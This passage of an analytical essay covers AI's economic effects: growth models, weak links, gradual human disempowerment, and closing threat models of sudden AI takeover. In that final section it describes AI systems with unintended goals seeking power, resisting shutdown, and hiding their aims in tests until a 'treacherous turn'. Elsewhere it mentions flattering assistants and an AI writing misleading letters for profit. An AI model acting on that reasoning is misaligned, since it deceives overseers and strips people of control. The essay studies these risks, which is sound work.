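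For decades, events seemed to confirm the formula. It gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were about 4.1 billion. The bibliography on Stuart Umpleby's website lists a 1987 note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date. By 2020, however, population was far below the formula's figure, at about 7.8 billion people instead of about 27 billion.

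*End of the world in 2026?*, an online analysis that dates the split to around 2000, attributes it to the model's lack of any limit on resources. But population growth has been slowing since the 1960s mainly because birth rates fell, as Faktoje (2024), an Albanian fact-checking service, points out. People had fewer children as they became richer, not because they ran out of food, and the formula did not account for that choice.

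This failure supports both sides of the argument about AI. In Kremer's cycle, more people produced more ideas, more ideas produced more food, and more food produced more people, until the last step broke. That break would explain why growth in the leading economies has been steady for over a century. Machines might repair the step, since a richer firm can buy more of them, and growth might then accelerate again. But von Foerster's curve fitted nearly two thousand years of data and passed more than thirty years of further checks with no sign that it would fail, so a curve fitted to AI's much shorter history deserves less trust.

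### Weak links

Thorstad described a tenfold limit on speeding up a program when a tenth of its steps stay slow. The same limit applies to physical work if its tasks come in fixed proportions. Suppose machines learn to do nine-tenths of the work on a building instantly. A crew that used to take 100 days still needs ten days for the rest, even if everyone can switch to the remaining tasks. The gain is smaller if some of those tasks need someone else, such as a licensed inspector.

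Real economies are less rigid, since people can use more of what has become cheap and less of what has stayed expensive. The elasticity of substitution, σ, again measures how far they can do this. When it is below 1, every task remains essential, and unlimited amounts of some tasks still produce a finite total. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that lag behind "weak links". If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share c of all costs, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

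(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output. With σ at 0.5, making everything that software does infinitely productive would raise total output by about 2 per cent. A third of output goes to people whose work an AI agent at a computer might do. Making all that work infinitely productive would raise output by just under a fifth with σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, and by 50 per cent with σ at 0.5. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple.

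The smaller figures are less conclusive than they look because they assume that nothing else changes, whereas millions of office workers would look for other jobs. If they all moved into the work that still needed people and did it equally well, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be nearly 50%. That would still be a one-off rise, far from explosive growth, which suggests that even perfect automation of one kind of work has a limited effect by itself.

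Jones and Tonetti estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American business would have lost 87 per cent of its later productivity growth. Most of that growth came from handing people's tasks to machines that improved faster than people did, rather than from improving machines at tasks already automated.

Jones and Tonetti then project growth under two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern, and machines' productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Economic growth rises slowly from 2 per cent to about 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, and the gap is 9.5 points a year. Growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless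 some essential tasks always need people. If a few do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves become more productive, which they put at half a per cent a year.

The strength of the feedback in this model works like the exponent r in the growth equation, so an explosion is possible when it exceeds 1. It is 0.95 in the first scenario and 2.06 in the second. At 2.06, the simple equation would reach infinity after about 23 years, but the full model takes about 40 because machines first have to take over the weak links. The first scenario also calls for caution, because 0.95 is so close to the threshold that a modest change in the assumptions would turn very slow acceleration into an eventual explosion.

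The assumptions are also shaky. Nobody keeps records of when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate the dates. They call this measurement "heroic" and describe the paper as preliminary. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between the progress of machines and workers drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The second scenario starts with growth of 4.2 per cent in 2020 and speeds up from there, but the American economy has grown more slowly than that, apart from the rebound from the pandemic in 2021.

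Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint on growth and people in the AI industry expect machines to remove soon. The blogger Bayesian Investor takes the second view in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones. He puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13 per cent in 2040 but expects at least 30 per cent, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

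Both camps could accept the same equations and still disagree by a factor of ten, because the equations do not determine when machines will be able to rewire an old house or calm a confused patient. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Slow growth until then is therefore weak evidence about the eventual outcome. In Jones and Tonetti's first scenario, the paths to explosive growth and to stagnation look the same for 75 years.

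### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus wanted evidence that would show up earlier. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) defined the singularity as a point after which growth would rise sharply because improvements in information technology cascaded through the economy. He thought the central question was how easily information could substitute for other inputs. If it substitutes easily, cheap computing can eventually do most of the economy's work. If it doesn't, computing becomes nearly free and people spend their money on things it can't provide.

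It follows that, as an economy approached the singularity, productivity growth should rise and a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital. Nordhaus tested predictions like these and concluded in the final version of the paper, published in 2021, that the singularity was "not near". A participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts seven tests in the paper, of which five failed and two pointed to a singularity more than a hundred years away.

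Nordhaus's data came from before ChatGPT. The Stanford lab now updates the exercise every month, having dropped three of his indicators and added others. Its readings from 1 July 2026 compare with his list as follows:

| Nordhaus's indicator | Reading in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Not tracked, because it is hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | No break from recent levels |
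| Capital's share of income is rising | Strong evidence, continuing a long upward trend |
| Capital is growing faster than output | Not tracked, because cheap, productive machines could push the ratio down |
| Information technology's share of capital is rising | Strong evidence on one measure, mild on two others |
| More productivity growth is missing from official statistics | Not yet tracked |

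Six of the lab's 12 indicators are neutral, including output growth. Four give mild evidence of a transformation and two give strong evidence. The lab concludes that there is "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

Even the two strong readings are weaker evidence than they appear, because the lab compares recent values with the level each series had reached by 2010 and counts the continuation of an older trend as evidence. The capital share was rising well before chatbots were available, so it could be rated strong even if AI had no effect on it. The lab also examines whether capital could soon reproduce itself without people, by tracing how much of a good's price goes to owners of capital at every stage of the supply chain. In electronics, the industry closest to making its own successors, that share is flat or falling slightly, whereas it should be rising if machines were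 beginning to build machines on a large scale.

Real interest rates are a more forward-looking sign. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher returns, and productive machines should also push rates up. Rates are high but within their historical range. The lab counts this as mild evidence, though government borrowing could explain the high rates too.

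### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then at Princeton, gave the best-known explanation of why such effects might take decades. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people will absorb AI as they absorbed electricity and the internet, through a long series of decisions over which they keep control. A technology can be normal in this sense and still transform society, as those two did.

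The essay distinguishes four steps: the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, their adoption by people and firms, and the slower reorganisation of society around them. Headlines about AI mostly concern the first step, but economic effects depend on the other three, which are limited by how fast people and institutions change. The essay's main precedent is electric power. At first, factories replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners put a small motor on each machine, rebuilt factories around the flow of work and retrained their staff.

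The argument is strongest where mistakes can do serious harm. A widely used American tool for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a large number of false alarms. Hospitals that know about this will rightly test the next tool slowly. Developers also can't avoid the delay by making models more intelligent, since much of what an AI system needs to know about a hospital or a law firm exists only in the habits of its staff. The system has to learn it on the job, and people will limit what it may do while it learns.

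Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted the claim that people were adopting AI at record speed. Surveys found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

They have since clarified and narrowed the thesis. In a guide published later in 2025, they stressed that "normal" does not mean harmless or predictable. In a joint article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast and dangerous AI progress, they agreed that AI able to do nearly all human work would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future. They doubt that this will happen soon. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI will become able to do most intellectual work, which is the first condition for a break, and only partly about the speed of adoption.

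The economic data of 2026 fit their account so far. The Stanford lab's readings show no break in the growth of output, output per hour or overall efficiency, even though AI systems are far more capable than in 2023. Information-processing equipment has returned to a share of business equipment that it last held in the early 2000s, and software is a rising share of firms' combined software and research assets. Businesses are investing, but the statistics combine AI companies' own data centres with purchases by ordinary firms, so they can't show how widely AI has spread.

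Forecasts for the next few years vary, but all are modest compared with the explosive models. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data and arrived at 0.7 points a year. The larger figure would leave productivity about 7 per cent higher after a decade, which would be a very good result for a rich country.

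Flat productivity is stronger evidence against a transformation now than against one later. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, has argued that firms adopting a new general technology first spend heavily on training and reorganisation, which the accounts barely record as investment. Measured productivity can stagnate or fall for a while, then rise once these changes start to increase output. Factories went through such a delay when they adopted electricity. The 2026 figures could therefore come from either a slow technology or a fast one in its early stages.

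### Could AI workers go around slow organisations?

The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that people had to reorganise work to make use of earlier technologies, such as electric motors in factories, but advanced AI might do the reorganising itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that companies would find it awkward to fit chatbots into their routines, but easy to take on an AI system that behaves like a remote employee. It would read the manuals, join calls and use the same software as everybody else. On this view, adoption might be slow for years and then very quick, because the last improvements in AI would remove the need for firms to adapt.

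AI might transform the economy even if established firms never adopt it. New companies with almost no human staff could offer the same services more cheaply and take those firms' customers. The slowness of large organisations would then speed up the change, because the slowest would lose customers first.

How well this works depends on the industry. A company that sells translation or software can start with rented computers and reach customers everywhere in a week. But a company that wants to run hospitals needs buildings, licences, insurance and the trust of patients, and being run by AI would make several of those harder to get. Even where new entrants have clear advantages, they rarely replace the old firms entirely. Three decades after Amazon opened, online sellers made only about a sixth of American retail sales.

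Anthropic offers a small test, because it has cheap access to the best models, staff who want to use them, and work that AI does unusually well. It reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer, but METR estimates that the pace at which its models improve has only about doubled. A doubling is still remarkable, but the gap suggests that weak links persist even in an organisation that is trying harder than most to remove them.

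In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, the engineer Masoud Makrehchi (2025) proposes judging such changes by how quickly institutions absorb them. He thinks no past transition, from the invention of writing to the internet, was a true singularity, because people eventually brought each one under new rules. He suggests that AI would fit this pattern if labour markets, schools and the law adapt to it within years, but that a real break becomes more likely if it overwhelms them within months. The economic data of 2026 show no sign that AI is overwhelming them that quickly. However, years of warning would help only if governments used them, and a technology that spread slowly could still weaken workers' bargaining power at each stage.

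Some dangers could arrive before AI is widely adopted. Jones points out that weak links may bring the risks forward even while they delay the benefits, because damage to one link can stop the whole chain. He and Tonetti calculate that AI that was infinitely good at the tasks software now does would add about 2 per cent to output. Someone who used the same AI to break into a financial system or a virology laboratory could do enormous harm while the economy was still growing at 2 per cent a year.

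## Could people lose influence gradually?

Slow adoption of AI gives people more time to react, but it also means there is no obvious moment to act. A firm that replaces a twentieth of its staff with AI each year never makes a decision that anyone would call giving up control. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that enough decisions of this kind could leave people with almost no influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

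### Why institutions serve people

In many countries, governments and companies serve ordinary people fairly well, and most people would credit elections, laws and consumer choice. Kulveit and colleagues add another reason, which is that these institutions need people. A government that lets its population starve soon runs short of taxpayers and soldiers, and a company that treats its staff badly enough loses the workers it needs to operate. This dependence gives governments a reason to serve people even where nobody votes. It also gives elections some of their force, because a ruler who ignores a result risks strikes and mutinies.

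Their argument has six steps:

1. The large systems that shape people's lives broadly serve human interests today, but nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, and partly because they depend on human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
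5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from human interests, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The third step is the most contentious. Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries, and *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) notes that the harm to workers has mostly been temporary, because new tasks appeared for people to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could break this pattern. A machine that can do most intellectual work could learn most of the new tasks too, perhaps before anyone had retrained for them. The argument therefore assumes that the first condition for an irreversible break is met, but it doesn't assume superintelligence or an intelligence explosion.

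Suppose a lender makes more money when its customers misunderstand their loans. Some of its employees will refuse to write a misleading letter, and one may tell a journalist about the request. An AI system trained only to raise profits might write the letter every time.

### How the loss spreads

Over the long run, about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to workers. Wages give most people influence over what the economy produces, because firms make what people with money will buy. If machines did nearly all the work, that income would go to whoever owned them, and firms would increasingly produce for the owners.

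Firms could foresee this and still replace workers with machines. *The AI Layoff Trap* models a market in which a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, while the loss of the worker's spending is spread across all firms. Suppose ten equal firms share a market, and one replaces a worker who earned and spent $50,000 a year. It saves $50,000, minus the cost of the machine, and loses about $5,000 in sales. The other nine lose about $45,000 between them. In the model, every firm has the same incentive to replace workers, and no voluntary agreement among them would hold. A basic income would raise living standards but wouldn't change this incentive. The model isolates one mechanism, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a real economy.

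Culture has had a different safeguard. A belief that stopped its followers from working or having children tended to disappear along with them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this safeguard would no longer apply once machines kept society running, and a society could hold ruinous beliefs for much longer without suffering the consequences. Meanwhile, AI would produce more of what people read and watch, and many people would have AI companions.

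There is some early evidence about individuals, though it falls far short of showing that a whole culture could drift out of human control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that an exchange could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's own value judgements or lead to actions the user would not endorse. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave higher ratings to conversations with this potential, so a company that trained its models to win approval could unintentionally make the problem worse.

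In government, elections could continue while officials understood less and less of the detail. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, draft those laws and even explain what the law is. A minister who insisted on understanding everything would slow the department down, and human decision-making might come to look like "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized". Automated police and soldiers would matter even more, because they might not refuse orders as human soldiers sometimes have. In February 1917 the Russian monarchy fell after the garrison in Petrograd refused to go on shooting at crowds.

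When one system stops serving people, they normally use another to correct it. If wages collapsed, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this only shifts the burden to another system. People who used to live on wages would depend on the government's goodwill when it needed them less than ever. They would have to rely on the press and public opinion to hold the government to account, but AI companies could use their growing profits to pay for lobbying and for much of what the public reads.

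However, the links between the systems don't by themselves make things worse. A healthy democracy could regulate the economy and the media, and they would in turn help keep the democracy healthy. For people to lose influence gradually, the pressure to replace them has to be stronger than the resistance from everyone who would be worse off.

### A state that no longer needs wages

Some invented figures show how a government's incentives could change. A country has a national income of $1,000 billion, of which $600 billion goes to workers as wages and $400 billion to owners of capital. The government taxes both at 30 per cent and raises $300 billion, $180 billion of it from wages. A general strike would cut off that $180 billion and most of the rest too, because factories would be idle.

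Now suppose AI doubles national income to $2,000 billion while wages shrink to $100 billion. At the same tax rate, revenue rises to $600 billion, and only $30 billion comes from wages. The government would lose a twentieth of its revenue if every worker went on strike, but a fifth if one AI company with profits of $400 billion moved abroad. It would therefore have good reason to listen to the company before the workers.

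This government could afford to pay everybody generously, but it would no longer have a financial motive to do so. Governments used to recover the cost of schools through the taxes pupils paid as adults, and this one would not. Elections would still give politicians a reason to fund schools, but nobody knows how long elections would stay fair if people who wanted to rig them had little to fear from voters.

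*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a version of this problem that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the "intelligence curse". They named it after the resource curse, the hypothesis that countries rich in natural resources tend to have less democracy, slower development and weaker civil liberties. Kulveit and colleagues draw a similar comparison with rentier states, which live mainly on income from resources such as oil.

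*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil has paid for free health care and many government jobs. But neither country lets its citizens vote out their ruler. These two cases suggest that a government can look after people it does not need, but that the government decides how.

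Political scientists disagree about whether dependence on natural resources makes governments more authoritarian. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters tended to be more authoritarian. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing reliance on resources did not make governments more authoritarian. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large change in a government's source of revenue.

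But Norwegians also kept working, so their government still needed them. Even autocratic oil states have depended on some of their people. In 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike, and the loss of exports helped bring down the Shah. An AI economy that could maintain itself would have no equivalent of those workers, so in this respect the comparison with oil understates the danger.

### Kasirzadeh's slow road to collapse

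*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a gradual process that ends very differently, in societal collapse. It compares two kinds of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent decline in humanity's prospects. In the usual account, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive, a superintelligent system causes a single abrupt catastrophe. In her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

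She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 that she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and the infringement of rights. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Hackers use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and forged material is so common that rational public debate is hardly possible. None of these problems would end civilisation by itself. But a country that could normally repair a damaged power grid in a week might fail to do so if half the population believed the official instructions were fake and the government had no money for repairs.

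Kasirzadeh compares this gradual process to a power station failure that can overload other stations, and to climate change, where each emission seems minor. She allows for partial recoveries, but the trend matters more than any single setback. Because each harm looks manageable, people may treat the harms as separate problems.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts this account and gradual disempowerment under one heading, but the two describe nearly opposite outcomes. Society's systems break down in Kasirzadeh's account, while in Kulveit's they may run better than ever but benefit something other than people. Backup power stations and stockpiles would help against a breakdown. They could make gradual disempowerment worse, since a system that can survive any disruption is also harder for protesters to disrupt. A collapse might not end human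 direction, because survivors could be left in charge of a much poorer world with most of the AI gone.

### Jedlička and the missing opposition

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences credits both accounts with bringing the economy, politics and culture into a debate that had mostly been about machines. But he thinks both still treat society as something technology acts on, not as something that acts itself. Almost all the feedback loops they describe increase the danger. For example, unemployment weakens the state, which then fails to regulate AI, which causes more unemployment. In a real society, unemployment also produces angry voters, strikes and new parties, and some of these counteract the loop.

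How people react depends on what they believe is happening. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers wrongly believe a bank is failing, withdraw their money, and so make it fail. Workers may likewise blame AI for layoffs that their managers' mistakes caused, and the political effect will be the same as if AI had caused them. Jedlička also borrows the historian Alex Roland's idea that a technology only makes something possible, and people decide whether to do it.

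Some people will resist losing influence. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI in scripts. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier victims of automation did. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, facing a resistance movement of people AI has displaced. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but mostly assume AI-equipped security forces would contain it.

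Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly across the world, because institutions differ from place to place. The European Union has strong labour protections and binding rules on AI, the Chinese state keeps tight control over its companies, and the United States has relied much more on voluntary measures. One early decision can set a direction for generations, as a British law of 1846 did when it settled the width of most railway tracks. Private attachments could also affect the outcome in either direction. In a study he cites, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. People who grow up with robot companions may come to defend them, while others who feel that machines are managing their lives may rebel.

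His criticism is persuasive but incomplete, because he still has to show that resistance would work, and his own examples are discouraging. Troops put down the machine-breakers, and the factories stayed. Workers later won far more by organising strikes, but AI threatens the bargaining power that made strikes work. Resistance therefore has the best chance early on, while strikes still cost employers a lot of money. A movement that formed only after most people had lost their jobs would be much weaker. National differences also offer only partial protection, because a cautious country keeps its people in charge only if less cautious rivals can't outcompete or coerce it.

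There are signs that political conflict over AI begins before mass unemployment. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, argues that the conflict is about more than compensation for lost jobs. Workers lose power long before they lose their jobs if an algorithm monitors them or their employer can threaten to replace them with a cheaper machine. Workers may react differently, though. *What is Work For?* (2026) surveyed workers in Denmark, India, Britain and the United States. Those who worked mainly for the money were the most likely to expect AI to harm their country's political system, and those who cared most about status were the least worried. The gap was noticeable but modest, at about a third of a standard deviation.

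### The social singularity

Jedlička's most original suggestion is that people's expectation of a technological singularity could transform society before the technology does. He calls this break in social life the social singularity. Protests and slow-moving regulation do not qualify by themselves, because the response has to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI.

Suppose most voters became convinced that office work would vanish within five years. They might elect a government that banned AI from public offices and taxed it heavily everywhere else. Investors would withdraw, laboratories would close, and the machines people feared might never be built. In that case, belief in the forecast would have kept it from coming true. Jedlička also allows that people might ignore the warnings and the technological singularity might follow.

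Fear can also speed up a technology. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because its scientists thought Germany might build one first, and a government that expects a rival to reach superintelligence may fund its own project for the same reason. So we can't use the idea of a social singularity to predict whether AI development will speed up or slow down. A social singularity would also be hard to recognise at the time, since a wave of protest counts as one only if it later turns out to have changed the course of AI.

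Jedlička acknowledges that he offers no complete predictive model and doesn't specify when one social force would outweigh another. He notes that a failed uprising could strengthen the people it was aimed at and permanently set the country's path. He also warns against survivorship bias, because societies that escaped earlier technological traps may not escape one created by machines smarter than people. He accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for many years before unrest suddenly broke out. If he is right, a smooth, unopposed decline is unlikely, but people could still lose their influence.

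### Would loyal machines protect people?

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that humanity as a whole would lose power unless AI were misaligned. It argues that if people stopped earning wages, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. AI could manage their investments, and governments could tax any money that AI systems earned for themselves. The likely result would be a small group of very powerful humans. The post challenges defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument to explain how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would let themselves be sidelined when truthful, superintelligent advisers could warn them. It accepts that everyone could lose power even with well-aligned AI, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

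This objection is consistent with much of the argument for a break. If "people" means humanity at large, a world run by a few hundred owners and officials already meets the third condition. Even by the post's account, states might neglect citizens whose work they no longer needed, without anyone plotting to seize power.

Defenders of the stronger claim reply that those at the top may own and command things only in name. British tax officials still work for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king can't spend the revenue as he likes. The monarchy's formal power has outlasted its real power, although the decline wasn't smooth. Parliament had Charles I beheaded in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688 after trying to rule without its consent. Ownership is also less secure for someone with no other income. A worker who loses her savings can still earn, whereas someone who lives entirely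 on shares depends on the state to keep protecting those shares.

Another reply is that competition could reduce people's influence even if they keep their formal authority. Suppose managers at one trading firm tell their AI to make as much money as possible, while managers at another insist on understanding and approving every large deal. If deals take seconds and approval takes a day, the second firm will lose business, even though its managers keep their authority within it. However, this argument assumes that speed decides everything and that nobody can change the rules. Governments already require drug companies to spend years on trials before selling a medicine, so a company can't win the market by skipping them.

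Many hopes for preserving people's influence depend on AI assistants that would represent each person's interests. An honest assistant could read a thousand-page bill overnight and tell a voter how it would affect her. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that the gains from automation must go to someone and can be redistributed. With good advice, people might use those powers better than they do now.

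This may not be enough, for several reasons. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an adviser whose influence grows as its user relies on it, so a system that only gives advice can still end up in control. The assistants may also be unequal, leaving a citizen with one cheap assistant to face ministries and corporations with thousands of better ones. And good advice is of limited use to people who have nothing to bargain with, such as workers whose labour is no longer needed. Assistants would help most while people still had jobs, savings and fair elections.

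People might not want the truth either. To make the best case for gradual disempowerment, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* imagines about twenty leading AI companies competing for customers. Most people choose flattering assistants that play down distant risks. These users come to believe that AI systems deserve resources of their own, and they take warnings from users of more honest systems as insults. The few who stay careful use AI less and gradually lose wealth and influence. The post finds this case more convincing than its author had expected, but still much less worrying than AI that actively seeks power. It also doubts that such systems would stay half-aligned for long, because millions of them could work on improving alignment while the decline was still under way.

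Finally, the post argues that a slow problem leaves time to study and correct it, possibly with help from AI, so most of the work can wait. Climate change weakens this argument, because governments have acted too slowly to stop the warming despite decades of warnings from scientists. Waiting makes sense only if people will have as much power to act later as they have now, which is the point in dispute.

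### Wages, jobs and labour's share

If people are losing economic leverage, workers' share of national income should be falling. The Stanford lab's readings for capital's share imply that it has fallen in the United States. But much of the fall came between about 2000 and the early 2010s, and economists have blamed competition from imports, weaker unions and the growth of very large firms that employ few people for their size. Some of the fall may also reflect changes in how statisticians count income from software and self-employment. AI could be adding to the trend, but its contribution can't be measured from workers' overall share.

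Pay can rise while labour's share of national income falls. If national income rises from 100 to 150 and labour's share drops from 60 to 50 per cent, total wages rise from 60 to 75. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds in its baseline model that AI raises wages while shifting income towards capital. Workers in such an economy would be better off but have less leverage, so rising pay is not good evidence that people are keeping their influence.

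The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records covering millions of American workers. Between late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. The affected occupations included software development and customer service. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to replace workers rather than assist them.

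Other changes in the same years may have contributed to the gap. American interest rates rose steeply from 2022, technology companies cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic, and a tax change made it more expensive to employ software developers. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to rule out such causes by comparing occupations within the same firm and by leaving out technology companies, and the pattern remained. That makes AI a more likely cause, but a general reluctance to hire beginners for office work could also explain the pattern. If AI is responsible, the gap should appear in countries that had no such tax change and persist after interest rates fall again.

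Broader studies from the same year found little change. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect on pay or hours in 11 exposed occupations. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than during the spread of the internet, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. These results are compatible with the losses among young workers, because a firm can stop hiring beginners for several years before its total staff or average pay changes much.

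Fewer junior jobs would affect companies as well as the young people who miss out on them. Senior programmers, lawyers and auditors learned to spot mistakes by doing the routine work that AI now does most cheaply. If firms stop training beginners, in fifteen years there may be too few people who can tell whether a machine's work is any good, and companies would have to trust the machines.

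## Could AI systems take control suddenly?

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power against the wishes of the people meant to control them. This differs from a gradual loss of human influence, which could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Systems attempting a takeover would have a reason to prepare quietly and then move fast, because people could still stop them if they noticed early enough.

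### The argument

Most versions of the argument for expecting a takeover rely on four premises:

1. Developers will build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals over long periods.
2. Training may give some of these systems goals that their makers did not intend.
3. Power helps with almost any goal, so such systems will have a reason to seek it.
4. Some of them could gain enough power that people could no longer correct them.

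Commercial demand supports the first premise. A firm will pay far more for a system that can run a six-month project than for one that answers questions, and running a project requires planning and overcoming obstacles.

The second premise follows from how developers make AI. Instead of writing goals into a model, they train it by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its behaviour scores well, and a model can score well for the wrong reasons. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare training with evolution. People evolved a taste for sweet food because sugar helped their ancestors survive, but they later invented sweeteners with no food value. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) object that these models are hard to understand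 because they are complex, and that this doesn't prove they have strategies of their own. That is true, but the premise requires only that developers can't reliably check which goals a model has learned.

The third premise rests on an idea that Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence in *Superintelligence*. A system that has to prove theorems and one that has to sell shoes both do better with more computers and money, and both fail if someone switches them off. This holds even if neither system hates people or enjoys power. Bostrom also argued that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a system would not come to care about people just by becoming more intelligent.

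Bostrom's argument for the fourth premise is the "treacherous turn". A weak system with unintended goals does best by behaving well, because its developers would retrain it if it misbehaved. It would act on its own goals only once nobody could stop it. If so, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety. But this makes the argument suspiciously hard to refute, since a harmless system and one waiting for its chance would behave the same way in tests. The idea becomes easier to test if less capable systems, or ones that misjudge their chances, make clumsy attempts to take control that people can catch.

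### How confident its defenders are

Bostrom argued in the book that catastrophe was a plausible default outcome of building superintelligence, but he gave no probability. He spent many chapters on ways to avoid it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did put numbers on the argument, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split it into six conditions and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones held:

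| Condition | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI systems that make and carry out plans becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
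| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 per cent, and in 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The 5 per cent figure partly reflects doubt about whether anyone would build such systems. Treating the first two conditions as certain and keeping his other figures gives about 10 per cent. Also raising the third and fifth conditions to 90 per cent gives about 50 per cent.

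Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident. They hold that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. A person who plays chess against the best program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win, and they think the same is true of a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence. Yudkowsky also distrusts calculations like Carlsmith's, because people given a long list of conditions are tempted to assign each one a moderate probability, which multiplies out to a low overall probability.

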